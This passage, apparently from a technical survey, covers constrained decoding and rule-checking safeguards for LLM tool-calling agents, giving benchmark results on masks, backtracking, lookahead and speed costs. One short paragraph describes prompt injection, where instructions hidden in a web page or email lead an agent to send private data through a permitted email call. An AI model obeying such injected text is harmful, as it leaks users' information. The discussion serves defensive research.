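A program that only blocks calls can leave the agent with no way to finish its task. Anand and colleagues asked agents to book a business-class flight that company policy didn't allow. AgentSpec blocked the booking in 13 of 20 runs but didn't suggest booking economy instead, and in five runs the agent booked nothing. In another task, DynaGuard wrongly blocked 50 calls in a row, including simple lookups.

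*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having the agent write a branching plan before it calls any tool. A program then tries to prove that every path through the plan follows the rules and that the agent can't get stuck. For example, it rejects a plan that cancels a reservation without checking whether the customer has already taken one of the flights. While the agent acts, a monitor checks each call, much as Agent-C does. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent can consult the remaining steps of the plan.

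The table shows the share of tasks on τ²-bench, a newer version of τ-bench, that agents completed without breaking a rule. The first figure is for airline tasks and the second is for retail.

| Model | No safeguard | AgentSpec | Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34.0% / 20.2% | 50.0% / 19.3% | 60.0% / 35.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28.0% / 34.2% | 36.0% / 32.5% | 62.0% / 45.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% / 31.6% | 26.0% / 29.8% | 70.0% / 56.1% |
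| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.0% / 46.5% | 56.0% / 37.7% | 88.0% / 90.4% |

Soteria's conformance was 100% throughout. Without a safeguard, Opus 4.6 broke a rule in 18% of airline tasks, so stronger models still benefit from enforcement. He and colleagues corrected and added rules while reviewing the results, which also suggests that perfect conformance depends on who writes the rules and how carefully.

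With a checked plan but no monitor, GPT-5.4-mini followed the rules in 80% of airline tasks and completed 50% properly. Adding the monitor raised these figures to 100% and 60%. The study didn't include a test of the monitor without a plan, so it can't show how much the plan helps an agent recover.

He and colleagues conclude that an agent can be made safer without becoming less useful, but their results on 43 long computer tasks are less favorable. Opus 4.6 finished 30.2% of these tasks with no safeguard and 18.6% with Soteria, a loss for a user who cares mainly about getting the task done. Only 11.6% of the unguarded runs both finished the task and followed the rules, so Soteria still did better on that measure.

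#### Masks or written advice?

MENTOR, the system of Anand and colleagues, works out which calls are forbidden and which would bring the agent closer to completing its task. It can pass this on as written advice, such as "check the distance first", or also change the token probabilities:

$$\tilde p(x)\propto\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } x \text{ leads only to forbidden calls}\\ p(x)+\eta b & \text{if } x \text{ continues a useful call}\\ p(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

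This method combines a hard constraint on forbidden tools with a soft preference for useful ones. The researchers set $\eta$ to 0.5. The counter $b$ starts at 1 and grows each time the agent puts off the useful call. If a preferred token originally has a probability of 0.02 and the program changes no others, its new probability is 0.52/1.5, or about 35%. MENTOR still checks the finished call, because arguments that are each acceptable alone can break a rule together.

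Written advice alone helped recent commercial models. On airline tasks adapted from τ²-bench, the share that GPT-5.4 mini completed correctly in all five attempts rose from 34% to 61%. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it rose from 55% to 64%.

Changing the probabilities as well was often worse than advice alone. It lowered the scores of all four open-weight models in both simulated banking and simulated healthcare tasks. Qwen3-8B succeeded in all five attempts on 80% of banking tasks with advice alone and 63% with both. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers also turned off top-p sampling when they changed the probabilities. In a different set of tasks, Llama 3.1 8B sometimes failed to follow the advice and did better when MENTOR also controlled its tokens.

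## Does a valid call mean a correct call?

A valid call names a listed tool and gives its arguments in the right form, but the tool or the arguments can still be wrong for the task. Sometimes the mask causes the mistake by leaving the model only unlikely ways to finish a name it has begun. Even so, constraints have raised correctness in most direct comparisons, as long as they permitted the right answer.

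### Valid calls with the wrong content

A mask checks the form of a value, not what the value refers to. If a flight ID must be two letters and five digits, the mask permits `FL99999` even if no such flight exists. A program can prevent this by permitting only the IDs that `FindFlight` has just returned, but the model may still choose a flight the user doesn't want. It may also call a real tool that doesn't suit the request, as with the earlier call to `FindRentalCar`.

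A valid call can still be incorrect. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) had small models, with fewer than 3 billion parameters, write calls to a calendar tool. When only the prompt asked for JSON, 91.5% of the calls were correct. When the decoder enforced the tool's format, 48.0% were correct. All the calls in both groups were valid, so measuring only validity would have shown no difference.

This result is odd because a mask should remove almost nothing if the model's calls are already valid. The drop may come from a difference between the prompts, or from a mask that blocked the model's usual way of writing valid JSON, such as its spacing or field order. Ray recommends that developers report validity and correctness separately, along with the share of outputs that are valid but wrong.

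### When the mask leaves only a bad option

*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. A developer using version 2.0 of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, wants to calculate the rank of a matrix. The function for this was called `matrix_rank` in older versions, but in version 2.0 it is called `linalg.matrix_rank`. The mask permits only names that exist in version 2.0.

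| Name | In version 2.0? | Model's probability | Probability with the mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| `matrix_rank` | No | 57.44% | 0% |
| `linalg.matrix_rank` | Yes | 19.21% | 20.12% |
| `matrix_power` | Yes | 0.20% | 57.70% |

The model originally assigned the correct function, `linalg.matrix_rank`, a probability 96 times that of `matrix_power`, which does a different calculation. With the mask, `matrix_power` became almost three times as likely as `linalg.matrix_rank`.

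The cause is that `matrix_rank` and `matrix_power` begin the same way. The model gives `matrix` a probability of 60.46% as the first token, and the mask allows it because some valid names start that way. After `matrix_`, the model gives `rank` a probability of 99.59%. The mask blocks that token, so the next token has to come from the remaining 0.41%, where `power` is the most likely option. The model can't go back to the start and write `linalg`.

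The flight-booking agent could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose it has already called `GetAirports` and the model begins to write that name again. The mask allows `Get` but blocks `Airports`, so the model writes `GetPayInfo` instead. This call is well formed and follows the permitted order, but the model may have given it almost no probability.

### How AdapTrack backtracks

AdapTrack deletes tokens when the mask has removed most of what the model was likely to write next. For each partial text $x$, it keeps an estimate $Q[x]$ of the probability that the model would reach a valid ending without a mask:

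$$Q[x]=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } x \text{ is invalid}\\ 1 & \text{if } x \text{ is valid but its next tokens are unchecked}\\ \sum_u P(u\mid x)\,Q[xu] & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $xu$ is the text $x$ followed by the token $u$. The estimate starts at 1 and falls as the program discovers forbidden tokens. After `matrix_`, it falls to about 0.004, because the mask blocks `rank`.

The program then works backward and recalculates the probability of each earlier token. If a token had probability $p$ before the update and $p'$ after it, the program keeps the token with probability $p'/p$. Otherwise, it returns to that point and draws a different one. In the example, the probability of `matrix` falls from 60.46% to 0.55%, so the program keeps it with probability 0.55/60.46, or 0.91%. It almost always deletes `matrix_` and starts again, perhaps with the first token of `linalg.matrix_rank`.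 If the mask had blocked only an unlikely option, $p'/p$ would be close to 1 and the program would usually continue.

Li and colleagues prove that this preserves the model's relative preferences among the complete texts the program explored. They tested AdapTrack on 419 functions from version 1 of TensorFlow, another machine-learning library. Version 2 keeps these functions under longer names that begin with `compat.v1`. The prompt didn't include the installed version, so only the mask had that information. They also collected 1,000 examples from real code on GitHub. The table shows how often each model wrote the correct name on its first attempt with no mask, an ordinary mask and AdapTrack.

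| Model | TensorFlow 2 test | Real code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 7.2% / 18.4% / 54.9% | 21.7% / 35.6% / 49.3% |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 6.0% / 11.0% / 50.6% | 18.9% / 31.1% / 41.9% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 1.7% / 10.3% / 45.4% | 15.9% / 29.8% / 41.4% |
| CodeLlama Python 7B | 11.9% / 21.2% / 60.9% | 19.6% / 34.4% / 46.8% |

The ordinary mask helped every model, and backtracking helped much more. The program rarely had to go back far. In further tests, limiting backtracking to two to eight tokens preserved most of the benefit.

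These tests favor backtracking because the model often starts with a name that the mask will block. On general programming problems, backtracking improved first-attempt results over an ordinary mask by at most about five percentage points. On one set of problems, StarCoder2 and CodeLlama did better with no mask than with AdapTrack. Li and colleagues blame the type checker behind the mask, which rejected some correct programs, and backtracking can't recover an answer that the mask blocks.

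An agent's prompt usually lists its tools, so the model should start writing an unavailable name less often than in the TensorFlow test. The problem is more likely when the set of permitted tools changes during a plan but the prompt still lists every tool.

### Why masking changes the model's preferences

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, give a formal account of this distortion, which the earlier example of `GetPayInfo` and `FindFlight` also showed. Two of these researchers later worked on GreatGramma. Their target is the model's own distribution, restricted to valid texts. If $P(w)$ is the probability of a complete text $w$ and $L$ is the set of valid texts, the target is

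$$Q(w)=\frac{P(w)\,\mathbf 1[w\in L]}{\sum_{w'\in L}P(w')}$$

where $\mathbf 1[w\in L]$ is 1 for a valid text and 0 for any other. Discarding invalid texts gives exactly this distribution, but it can take an impractical number of attempts.

To get the same result one token at a time, the decoder would have to choose each token $w_i$ in proportion to

$$P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\times c(w_1,\dots,w_i)$$

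where $c$ is the probability that the model, continuing without a mask, would end with a valid text. An ordinary mask treats $c$ as 1 whenever a valid ending exists, however unlikely that ending is.

Özgü and colleagues illustrate the effect with a model that writes five binary digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The valid texts are `00000` and the 16 that start with 1, so each should have a probability of 1/17. The table shows what happens at the first digit.

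| First digit | Model's probability | Chance of a valid ending ($c$) | Correct probability | Probability with a mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/17 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 16/17 | 1/2 |

After a 0, only one of the 16 possible endings is valid, so the first digit should rarely be 0. But the mask allows either first digit and leaves their probabilities unchanged. If the model writes 0, the mask forces every later digit to be 0, so `00000` appears half the time instead of about 6%.

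The effect can make a model's output violate its instructions. When Park and colleagues asked the model Mixtral for a binary text ending in 1, its output did so about 90% of the time. With a mask that enforced the same rule about valid texts, only 30% of outputs ended in 1, because the model often began with 0 and the mask then forced it to write `00000`.

#### A mask can distort the distribution and still help

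It may seem to follow that masks make correct answers less likely. But Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that they don't, provided that the prompt and any earlier reasoning stay the same and the mask permits the correct answer. If $Y^*$ is that answer and $Z_t$ is the total probability of the permitted tokens at step $t$ on the way to it, then

$$P_{\text{mask}}(Y^*)=\frac{P(Y^*)}{Z_1Z_2\cdots Z_T}\ge P(Y^*)$$

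The inequality holds because each $Z_t$ is at most 1, so dividing by these totals never lowers the probability of the correct answer.

The PyTorch example fits this result. The mask did slightly better than no mask, raising the probability of `linalg.matrix_rank` from 19.21% to 20.12%. It did much worse than discarding invalid names and trying again, because most of the probability freed by blocking `matrix_rank` went to `matrix_power`.

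### Does correcting the distortion improve tool calls?

Park and colleagues built a decoder called ASAp that records how much probability the mask has removed after each partial text and uses that record when drawing the next sample. With enough samples, its distribution approaches the target, but some of their tests showed little progress after 2,000 samples.

ASAp's effect on correctness was mixed. On one problem that required a short program, it produced a correct solution in 1,588 of 2,000 samples, compared with 12 for an ordinary mask. On another, it produced only 69 correct solutions, compared with 363 for the mask. ASAp was still far from its target on the second problem, while the mask happened to favor the model's most likely answer. Even a perfect correction would only restore the model's original probabilities, which may favor a wrong answer.

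Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested a different correction on tool calls in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*. Their program develops several partial texts at once, weights each one to correct for the mask, and repeatedly replaces weak ones with copies of promising ones. A small statistical model estimates how likely each token is to lead to a valid ending.

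Llama 3.1 8B with an ordinary mask chose the correct function and arguments for 66.4% of 1,000 requests. Generating 16 texts with corrected weights raised this to 69.7%, and adding the statistical model raised it to 71.6%. With only one text, the statistical model made almost no difference. The total gain of about five percentage points is useful, but much smaller than AdapTrack's on the TensorFlow test. One likely reason is that each request listed the available functions.

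Dang and colleagues also point out that a call can be valid at every step and never finish, since the model might keep opening new brackets until it reaches the length limit. With an ordinary mask and a limit of 128 tokens, almost 5% of the JSON outputs failed to meet the constraint, even when the program generated several texts at once. A mask that allows a token only if the call can still finish within the limit after it reduced the failure rate to zero.

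Researchers have tried several other corrections. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) proposes a method that starts from a complete valid text and repeatedly revises it. In *TreeCoder*, Princis et al. (2025) note that this method can approach the target quickly on structured tasks, while methods that develop many texts in parallel suit graphics processors but need more memory.

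*GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model to work well under a particular grammar, without examples of correct answers. It rewards an output if it is likely given the input and if another copy of the model could reconstruct the input from it. The training improved greedy decoding with a mask by an average of 9.8 points across three tasks and three model sizes.

### Evidence that constraints raise correctness

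Maninger and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing 24 open-weight models on code that calls web services. The models wrote JavaScript, not the short JSON calls of a typical agent. The main test had 395 tasks for Asana, Google Calendar, Google Sheets and Slack. In one version, the model had to choose the service's address, method and arguments. In the other, the code already contained the right address and method, and the model supplied only the arguments.

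| Average result | Whole call | Arguments only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without a mask | 13% | 26% |
| Correct with a mask | 28% | 57% |
| Reported relative gain | 209% | 143% |
| Illegal addresses, methods or arguments with a mask | 0% | 0% |

The relative gains are larger than those calculated from the first two rows because the averages without a mask exclude models that never produced runnable code. There were seven such models in the whole-call version. Counting them as zero lowers the starting average to about 9%, which is consistent with a 209% gain.

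Every model that could use the mask improved on this test. Code Llama 70B rose from 30% to 50% on whole calls, while GPT-4o scored 58% without the mask. When asked only for the arguments, Code Llama 70B scored 72% with the mask, compared with 59% for GPT-4o. These models are old by current standards.

72% of the whole calls were still wrong, even though none contained illegal addresses, methods or arguments. Some used the wrong service address or unsuitable arguments, and others didn't run. Among models that could produce runnable code without a mask, the mask reduced the share of whole calls that ran from 92% to 81%. Maninger and colleagues suggest that the distortion described above may be the cause.

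The researchers also collected 28 tasks from real code. Without the mask, the models did better on these, averaging 47% for whole calls and 55% for arguments. The mask brought relative gains of 69% and 18%, but six of 23 models did worse on whole calls and three did worse on arguments. With so few tasks, one or two answers can noticeably change a model's result.

#### Adding documentation to the prompt

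Maninger and colleagues also searched the services' documentation for relevant passages and added them to the prompt. This raised the average for whole calls to 22% on the main test, but slightly lowered correctness when the model only had to supply arguments. The documentation helped models find the right address, but it also led them to add arguments that the task didn't need, which a mask permits as long as the arguments are real. For example, many used `opt_pretty`, an optional Asana setting that makes responses easier for people to read.

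Combining the documentation with the mask gave the best individual scores, 67% for whole calls and 73% for arguments. The average relative gain rose to 332% on whole calls, but on arguments it was 111%, less than with the mask alone. The combination also caused more models to score lower than they had with neither, including nine on the whole calls from real code.

### Does a required format harm reasoning?

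A format can also affect a model's answer before the mask removes anything. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested ten models on mathematics, science questions and logic puzzles. They compared free-form answers with answers in formats such as JSON, with and without a mask. The table shows their JSON results, averaged across the three subjects, as percentage-point differences from free-form answers. The models answered without a separate reasoning phase.

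| Model | JSON requested in the prompt | Same request with a mask |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | −8.3 | −12.1 |
| Qwen3 32B | −6.8 | −9.1 |
| SmolLM3 3B | −5.9 | −7.4 |
| OLMo 3 7B | −5.3 | −9.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | −2.2 | −3.1 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | −2.0 | −2.5 |
| GPT-5 nano | −5.9 | −3.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +1.5 | +1.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +1.9 | +4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | +4.7 | +1.5 |

The six open-weight models lost about five points on average when the prompt asked for JSON and another two when the decoder enforced it, so most of the loss came from the prompt. The three newer commercial models lost nothing, although GPT-5.4 nano did much worse when the decoder enforced other formats, such as XML.

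Nguyen and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion about masks. They tested eleven open-weight models and found that, with the same prompt and format, results with a mask were as good as or better than results without one. In one task, a model had to join the last letters of several names, and a second model then extracted the answer from its reasoning. Applying a mask only to this extraction raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 points for the six models reported.

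The two studies differ in how they treat answers in the wrong format. Lee and colleagues tried to recover these answers and gave credit if they were right, which removes one of a mask's main advantages. Nguyen and colleagues counted them as wrong, which is closer to tool use, where a program generally can't execute a malformed call. Their proof assumes that the reasoning stays the same, so it doesn't rule out harm when a mask controls the reasoning itself.

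Both studies support letting the model reason freely before imposing a format. Lee and colleagues recovered most of the lost accuracy by having the model answer in ordinary text and then reformat the answer, or by giving it a separate reasoning phase. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) found the same pattern in mathematical tasks and warns that forcing a function call without prior reasoning "can be catastrophic". It did not test constrained decoding, but the lesson can easily be applied there by starting the mask when the call begins, after the model has worked out what to do.

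There is less evidence about tool choice than about mathematics. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that a required output format can make open-weight models stop calling tools altogether. It suggests that producing the format competes with the decision to use a tool. A simpler possible cause is that a mask enforcing the final answer's format from the first token blocks the marker that opens a tool call.

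### Why the list needs a "no suitable tool" option

Restricting the list of permitted outputs to tool names can leave the model no way to decline. If no tool suits the request, every permitted output is then wrong.

One solution is to add an entry such as `NoSuitableTool` to the list and explain it in the prompt. If the model selects it, the program can ask the user for more information or explain that the agent can't help. But the shared-prefix problem can interfere with this option too. Suppose someone asks the flight-booking agent about the weather. In this invented example, each name begins with the token `Get`, `Find` or `No`:

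| Name | On the list? | Model's probability | After discarding invalid names | With a token mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `GetWeather` | No | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| `NoSuitableTool` | Yes | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| `GetAirports` | Yes | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| `FindFlight` | Yes | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

If the program discarded invalid names and tried again, the agent would decline 60% of the time. With an ordinary mask, it would call `GetAirports` 93% of the time, because the model starts to write `GetWeather`, and the only permitted name that begins with `Get` is `GetAirports`.

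Backtracking would largely fix this. After `Get`, only about 3% of the model's probability is on permitted tokens, which is a strong sign that it was generating a name that isn't on the list. A simpler approach is to have the model generate an answer in ordinary text about whether any tool is suitable, and apply the mask only if it then begins a call.

### Masks and attackers

An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. A mask limits the calls these instructions can produce. For example, it can prevent the agent from calling a payment tool that isn't on the list of permitted tools. But a permitted call can still serve the attacker. If the agent can send email to any address, it can send private information to the attacker in a valid call.

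## What do the constraints cost at inference time?

Enforcing constraints can add as little as 4% to the time a model takes to generate a call, or multiply the time for a whole plan by more than 25. The difference depends mainly on how much extra text the model generates. A token mask requires no extra text, only a calculation before each token. Lookahead search generates several trial continuations for every token it keeps. A rule checker such as Agent-C runs once per call, but the model has to generate the call again if the checker rejects it.

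### The cost of a mask

#### Preparing in advance or checking on the spot

A decoder can do most of the computation for its token masks before the agent starts or while the model generates text. At one extreme, it works out in advance which tokens are allowed in each situation the grammar can produce, and at the other, it prepares nothing and tests the whole vocabulary before every token.

Park and colleagues measured this trade-off when they tested GreatGramma. They used simplified grammars for Go, Java and Python, and three models' vocabularies of between 32,000 and 152,000 tokens. Every decoder had to reproduce the same handwritten programs, so the times per token include only the time spent calculating masks.

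| Decoder | Preparation | Time per token |
|---|---|---|
| Outlines | 2–5 seconds | 3.2–15.2 seconds |
| SynCode | 9–54 minutes | 47–71 milliseconds |
| GreatGramma | 25 seconds to 4 minutes | 5–32 milliseconds |

Outlines tests each token while the model generates text, so a 30-token call would take over 90 seconds even at its fastest. SynCode prepares for every possible sequence of grammar units up to a fixed length. GreatGramma prepares only for sequences that some token can produce, which is much faster. SynCode's per-token times exclude Go, where SynCode masked valid tokens.

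GreatGramma also sorts tokens in advance by whether their validity depends on earlier brackets. After the number `5` in a JSON call, for example, another digit is always valid and a quotation mark never is, but whether `]` or `}` is valid depends on which bracket is still open. The program checks its record of open brackets only for tokens like these last two. XGrammar sorts tokens similarly, but it failed on all three grammars, so the test produced no speeds for it.

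GreatGramma's speed advantage shrinks as the vocabulary grows. With the Python grammar, it produced masks almost nine times as fast as SynCode for the smallest vocabulary but only about twice as fast for the largest.

#### What this means for tool calls

The three grammars have between 353 and 520 rules each. A typical list of tools needs a much simpler grammar, so its masks should take less time to compute. Mask time matters because a model with 7 billion parameters can generate a token in about 11 milliseconds on recent hardware, so a mask that takes 30 milliseconds would be the slowest part of the process.

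A program can hide some of this delay by calculating the mask on the CPU while the GPU runs the model. This works because the mask depends only on the text already written, not on the model's probabilities for the next token. The GPU has to wait only if calculating the mask takes longer than running the model.

Preparation time is a problem mainly for agents that load new tools during a conversation. An agent with a fixed list of tools can prepare once and reuse the result for every customer. This can work even with ordering rules, because the program can prepare for the full list and then block the names outside the permitted set, as in the trie of flight-booking tools.

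#### Skipping fixed text

Constraints can also save time. Once the flight-booking agent has written the name `GetAirports`, whose only argument is a city, the next part of the call has to be `", "arguments": {"city": "`. The program can add this text itself instead of having the model generate it. FANTASE does this one token at a time.

SGLang, an open-source system for running language models, uses a compressed finite-state machine for the same purpose. It merges each chain of states that has only one way forward into a single step. The model still has to process the text added in that step, but this takes one pass, while generating the text would take one pass per token.

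The text is fixed only if the grammar allows no variation. If the grammar permits optional spaces, for example, the choice of whether to include each one is still open. The program also has to split the added text into tokens as the model's tokenizer normally would, or the model will continue from a token sequence that was rare in its training data.

### The cost of lookahead

#### Counting the trial tokens

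A lookahead decoder tries $k$ candidates for each token it keeps and continues each one for up to $L$ tokens. For a text of $T$ tokens, the number of trial tokens is therefore

$$N\le T\times k\times L$$

Roy and colleagues used ten candidates and a 32-token limit in FLAP, so the model may write up to 320 trial tokens for each token in the plan.

The real number is lower because a continuation stops at the end of the next call. Suppose a thought and its call take 30 tokens. A continuation then has from 29 to 0 tokens left to write, depending on where it starts, with an average of 14.5. Ten candidates at each position therefore take an average of 145 trial tokens. A plan with six such steps would contain 180 tokens and require about 26,000 trial tokens.

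A GPU can process the ten continuations in one batch, so the time doesn't have to grow tenfold. But the model still has to generate each continuation one token at a time, so even with perfect batching, the decoder in this example would run the model about 15 extra times for every token it keeps.

#### How long FLAP took

The table shows the average time per plan when the prompt contained all the workflows and the models wrote thoughts.

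| Decoding | Mistral-7B | MPT-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 8.8 seconds | 14.1 seconds |
| Beam search | 10.2 seconds | 27.9 seconds |
| Top-p sampling | 13.1 seconds | 17.7 seconds |
| FLAP | 222–251 seconds | 199–378 seconds |

With Mistral, FLAP took 25 to 29 times as long as greedy decoding. Part of the increase came from longer plans, since Mistral skipped many necessary calls without FLAP. The time per call rose roughly 20-fold, from 1.8 seconds to about 37. That is much closer to 15 extra runs per token than to 150, which suggests that the software processed the continuations in batches.

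The times are only a rough guide. With greedy decoding, Mistral took 19.7 seconds per plan without writing thoughts, more than twice as long as with them, although it had less text to produce. When the prompt contained only the relevant workflow, two versions of FLAP took about 115 seconds with Mistral and the other two took about 240, although the plans were of similar length. The paper doesn't explain either difference.

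Roy and colleagues ran FLAP on a single GPU with 24 GB of memory, one request at a time. They used standard software that was not designed for lookahead, and splitting a model across several GPUs made it slower. Better software and newer hardware would shorten these times, but lookahead would still require far more computation than greedy decoding.

One of their suggestions is to look ahead only once every few tokens. Looking ahead every five tokens would reduce the maximum from 320 trial tokens per kept token to 64. The decoder could look ahead even less often, only at the start of each step, and keep the best continuation in full. The model would then write ten versions of each step and discard nine, but the decoder could no longer switch to a different continuation partway through a thought.

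A four-minute delay would be too long for a customer waiting in a chat, but it matters less if the agent can reuse its plans. FLAP's test had only 13 types of request, and a company with so few could generate, check and store one plan for each.

### Speculative lookahead

Speculative decoding, a common way to speed up language models, has a small model draft several tokens and a large model check them. The large model can check the whole draft in one pass, which is faster than generating the tokens one at a time. In the simplest version, the large model accepts the drafted tokens that come before the first one it would have chosen differently.

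Nakshatri and colleagues combine this idea with lookahead. Their method works as follows:

1. The small model drafts a fixed number of tokens.
2. The large model checks the draft and accepts some or all of it.
3. A program scores how well the accepted part satisfies the constraints.
4. If the large model accepted enough of the draft and the score is high, the decoder keeps all the accepted tokens at once.
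5. If the large model rejected too much of the draft, it can write a token of its own, and the small model looks ahead from there.
6. If the score is still low, or the large model accepted a draft that breaks the constraints, the decoder compares several candidate tokens. The small model writes the continuation for each one.

The saving comes mostly from step 4, where one draft can supply several tokens of the final text. Ordinary lookahead discards every continuation.

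The researchers tested the method on two tasks. The first was the earlier task of writing a sentence with a set of required words, and the second was giving a harmless answer to someone trying to obtain a harmful one. The first figure in each cell is the speed relative to ordinary lookahead, and the second is the share of outputs that satisfied the constraint. The small OPT model had 125 million parameters, and the small Qwen model had 500 million.

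| Method | OPT-13B, words | OPT-13B, harmlessness | Qwen1.5-7B, words | Qwen1.5-7B, harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lookahead | 1 / 93.1% | 1 / 91.8% | 1 / 96.2% | 1 / 97.2% |
| Small model writes all continuations | 5.4 / 81.7% | 7.2 / 89.7% | 2.5 / 94.3% | 2.4 / 97.3% |
| Speculative lookahead | 5.5 / 79.8% | 12.2 / 87.9% | 3.0 / 93.0% | 5.4 / 95.6% |
| Greedy decoding | 8.6 / 60.8% | 14.7 / 80.3% | 9.0 / 85.7% | 15.4 / 91.8% |

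Across all the models tested, ordinary lookahead cost 8.6 to 15.4 times as much as greedy decoding. Speculative lookahead was 3.0 to 12.2 times as fast as ordinary lookahead. (The paper's abstract gives a lower limit of 2.2, but in the results that figure belongs to the simpler method, in which the small model writes all the continuations.)

On the word task, the simpler method was almost as fast as speculative lookahead and satisfied the constraint slightly more often. Speculative lookahead had a clearer speed advantage on the harmlessness task, probably because most drafts were already harmless and the decoder could keep long stretches of them.

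These speeds are calculations, not clock times. Nakshatri and colleagues counted how often each model ran and estimated the cost per token as

$$P=c\,n_{\text{small}}+n_{\text{large}}$$

where $n_{\text{small}}$ and $n_{\text{large}}$ are the numbers of runs per token, and $c$ is the cost of running the small model relative to the large one. They left out the time for scoring, which was negligible in their tests.

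Nobody appears to have tested speculative lookahead on plans of tool calls, although Roy worked on both this method and FLAP. If the same gains applied, FLAP's plans would take about 20 to 85 seconds with Mistral. But the small model would have to write sensible thoughts and name real tools, or the large model would reject its drafts. FLAP also chooses the best of ten scores, while speculative lookahead needs a threshold for a good enough score, which a developer would have to tune on example requests. A drop in constraint satisfaction like OPT's on the word task would also undo some of FLAP's improvement in the order of calls.

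### The cost of checking rules

Kamath and colleagues measured the time and GPU memory that Agent-C used with Qwen3-32B, on a machine with four H100 GPUs. The table gives averages per task.

| Safeguard | Ordinary tasks | Tasks with a forbidden request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 333 seconds, 67.7 GB | 28 seconds, 64.8 GB |
| AgentSpec | 409 seconds, 67.7 GB | 25 seconds, 64.6 GB |
| Agent-C | 480 seconds, 69.7 GB | 50 seconds, 66.3 GB |
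| DynaGuard | 494 seconds, 81.4 GB | 44 seconds, 80.3 GB |

Agent-C increased the time for ordinary tasks by 44% and memory use by 3%. DynaGuard needed much more memory because it runs a second language model. On tasks with a forbidden request, Agent-C took 79% longer than an agent with no safeguard, though these conversations were short.

The paper doesn't show how much of the extra time went to the solver. Rewriting rejected calls must have taken some of it, and longer conversations may have added more, since an agent that follows the rules may have more steps to complete.

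Agent-C takes longer per task but less time per successful task. Dividing the average time by the share of tasks completed within the rules gives roughly 1,000 seconds per success with Agent-C and 1,450 without a safeguard. This advantage depends on the model. Qwen3-32B completed about twice as many tasks within the rules with Agent-C, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained only a few percentage points, which might not make up for the extra time.

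The solver's formula includes every earlier call, so checks require more computation as a conversation gets longer. Agent-C limits this growth by reusing results from previous checks, and it stops any check after two minutes. A call can run only if the solver confirms that it follows the rules, so a check that times out blocks even a valid call.

### Using the structure of calls to save time

#### Drafting several arguments at once

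Much of a tool call can be predicted from the tool's description. *SchemaFill* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this information to speed up speculative decoding. If a user asks for flights from New York to Chicago, for example, the agent might call `GetAirports` once for each city. An ordinary decoder has to finish the first call before it starts the second, but SchemaFill can draft "Chicago" for the second call while the model is still writing the first.

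The program compares the words in the request with the tool descriptions and predicts up to three calls. A small drafting model then proposes values for several of their arguments at once. The program joins these values with the names, brackets and other text it expects between them, and the main model checks the result in one pass. As in other speculative decoding, the main model accepts the text up to the first mistake and supplies the correct token.

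Chen and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-7B on two sets of requests, Glaive and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). Glaive requests usually needed one call with about two arguments, while BFCL requests needed an average of three calls with more than seven arguments in total. The table shows the number of tokens per second and, in brackets, how often the output exactly matched ordinary greedy decoding.

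| Method | Glaive | BFCL |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 91 | 93 |
| EAGLE-3, a general speculative decoder | 225 (100%) | 201 (100%) |
| ToolSpec, a speculative decoder for tool calls | 194 (100%) | 241 (100%) |
| Arguments written in parallel without a check | 220 (83%) | 233 (62%) |
| SchemaFill | 341 (100%) | 376 (100%) |

SchemaFill was 3.7 times as fast as greedy decoding on Glaive and 4.1 times as fast on BFCL. Much of the gain came from predicting the structure of the calls. On BFCL, this alone raised the speed from EAGLE-3's 201 tokens per second to 298. Drafting later arguments in advance raised it to 330, and checking text from several calls together raised it to 376.

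The main model's check is essential because arguments can depend on one another. When the model wrote each argument without seeing the others, 3.0% of responses differed from the ordinary output after the first argument and 49.5% after the eighth, even though the researchers had supplied the correct tools and argument names.

SchemaFill guarantees the same text that the main model would have written on its own, so a call can still be invalid. If the main model would have called a tool that doesn't exist, SchemaFill produces the same call faster. A developer could presumably add a mask to the main model's check, but the researchers didn't test this. SchemaFill also can't draft a value that depends on a call that hasn't run yet. For example, `FindFlight` needs an airport code from `GetAirports`, so the agent still has to wait for that code.

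#### Diffusion models

Diffusion language models choose tokens for many positions at once, so masking each position separately doesn't work. Suppose a tool's name has two parts. The model gives `Find` a probability of 0.6 and `Get` 0.4 for the first part, and `Flight` and `Airports` 0.5 each for the second. All four tokens occur in permitted names, so the masks allow them. But if the model chooses the two parts independently, half the time it will write `FindAirports` or `GetFlight`, neither of which exists.

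Dang and Ermon (2026), in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, solve this by choosing all the tokens together. If $p_i$ is the model's distribution for position $i$ and $C$ is the set of valid texts, their decoder draws a text $x$ with probability

$$p(x\mid C)\propto\mathbf 1[x\in C]\prod_{i=1}^{L}p_i(x_i)$$

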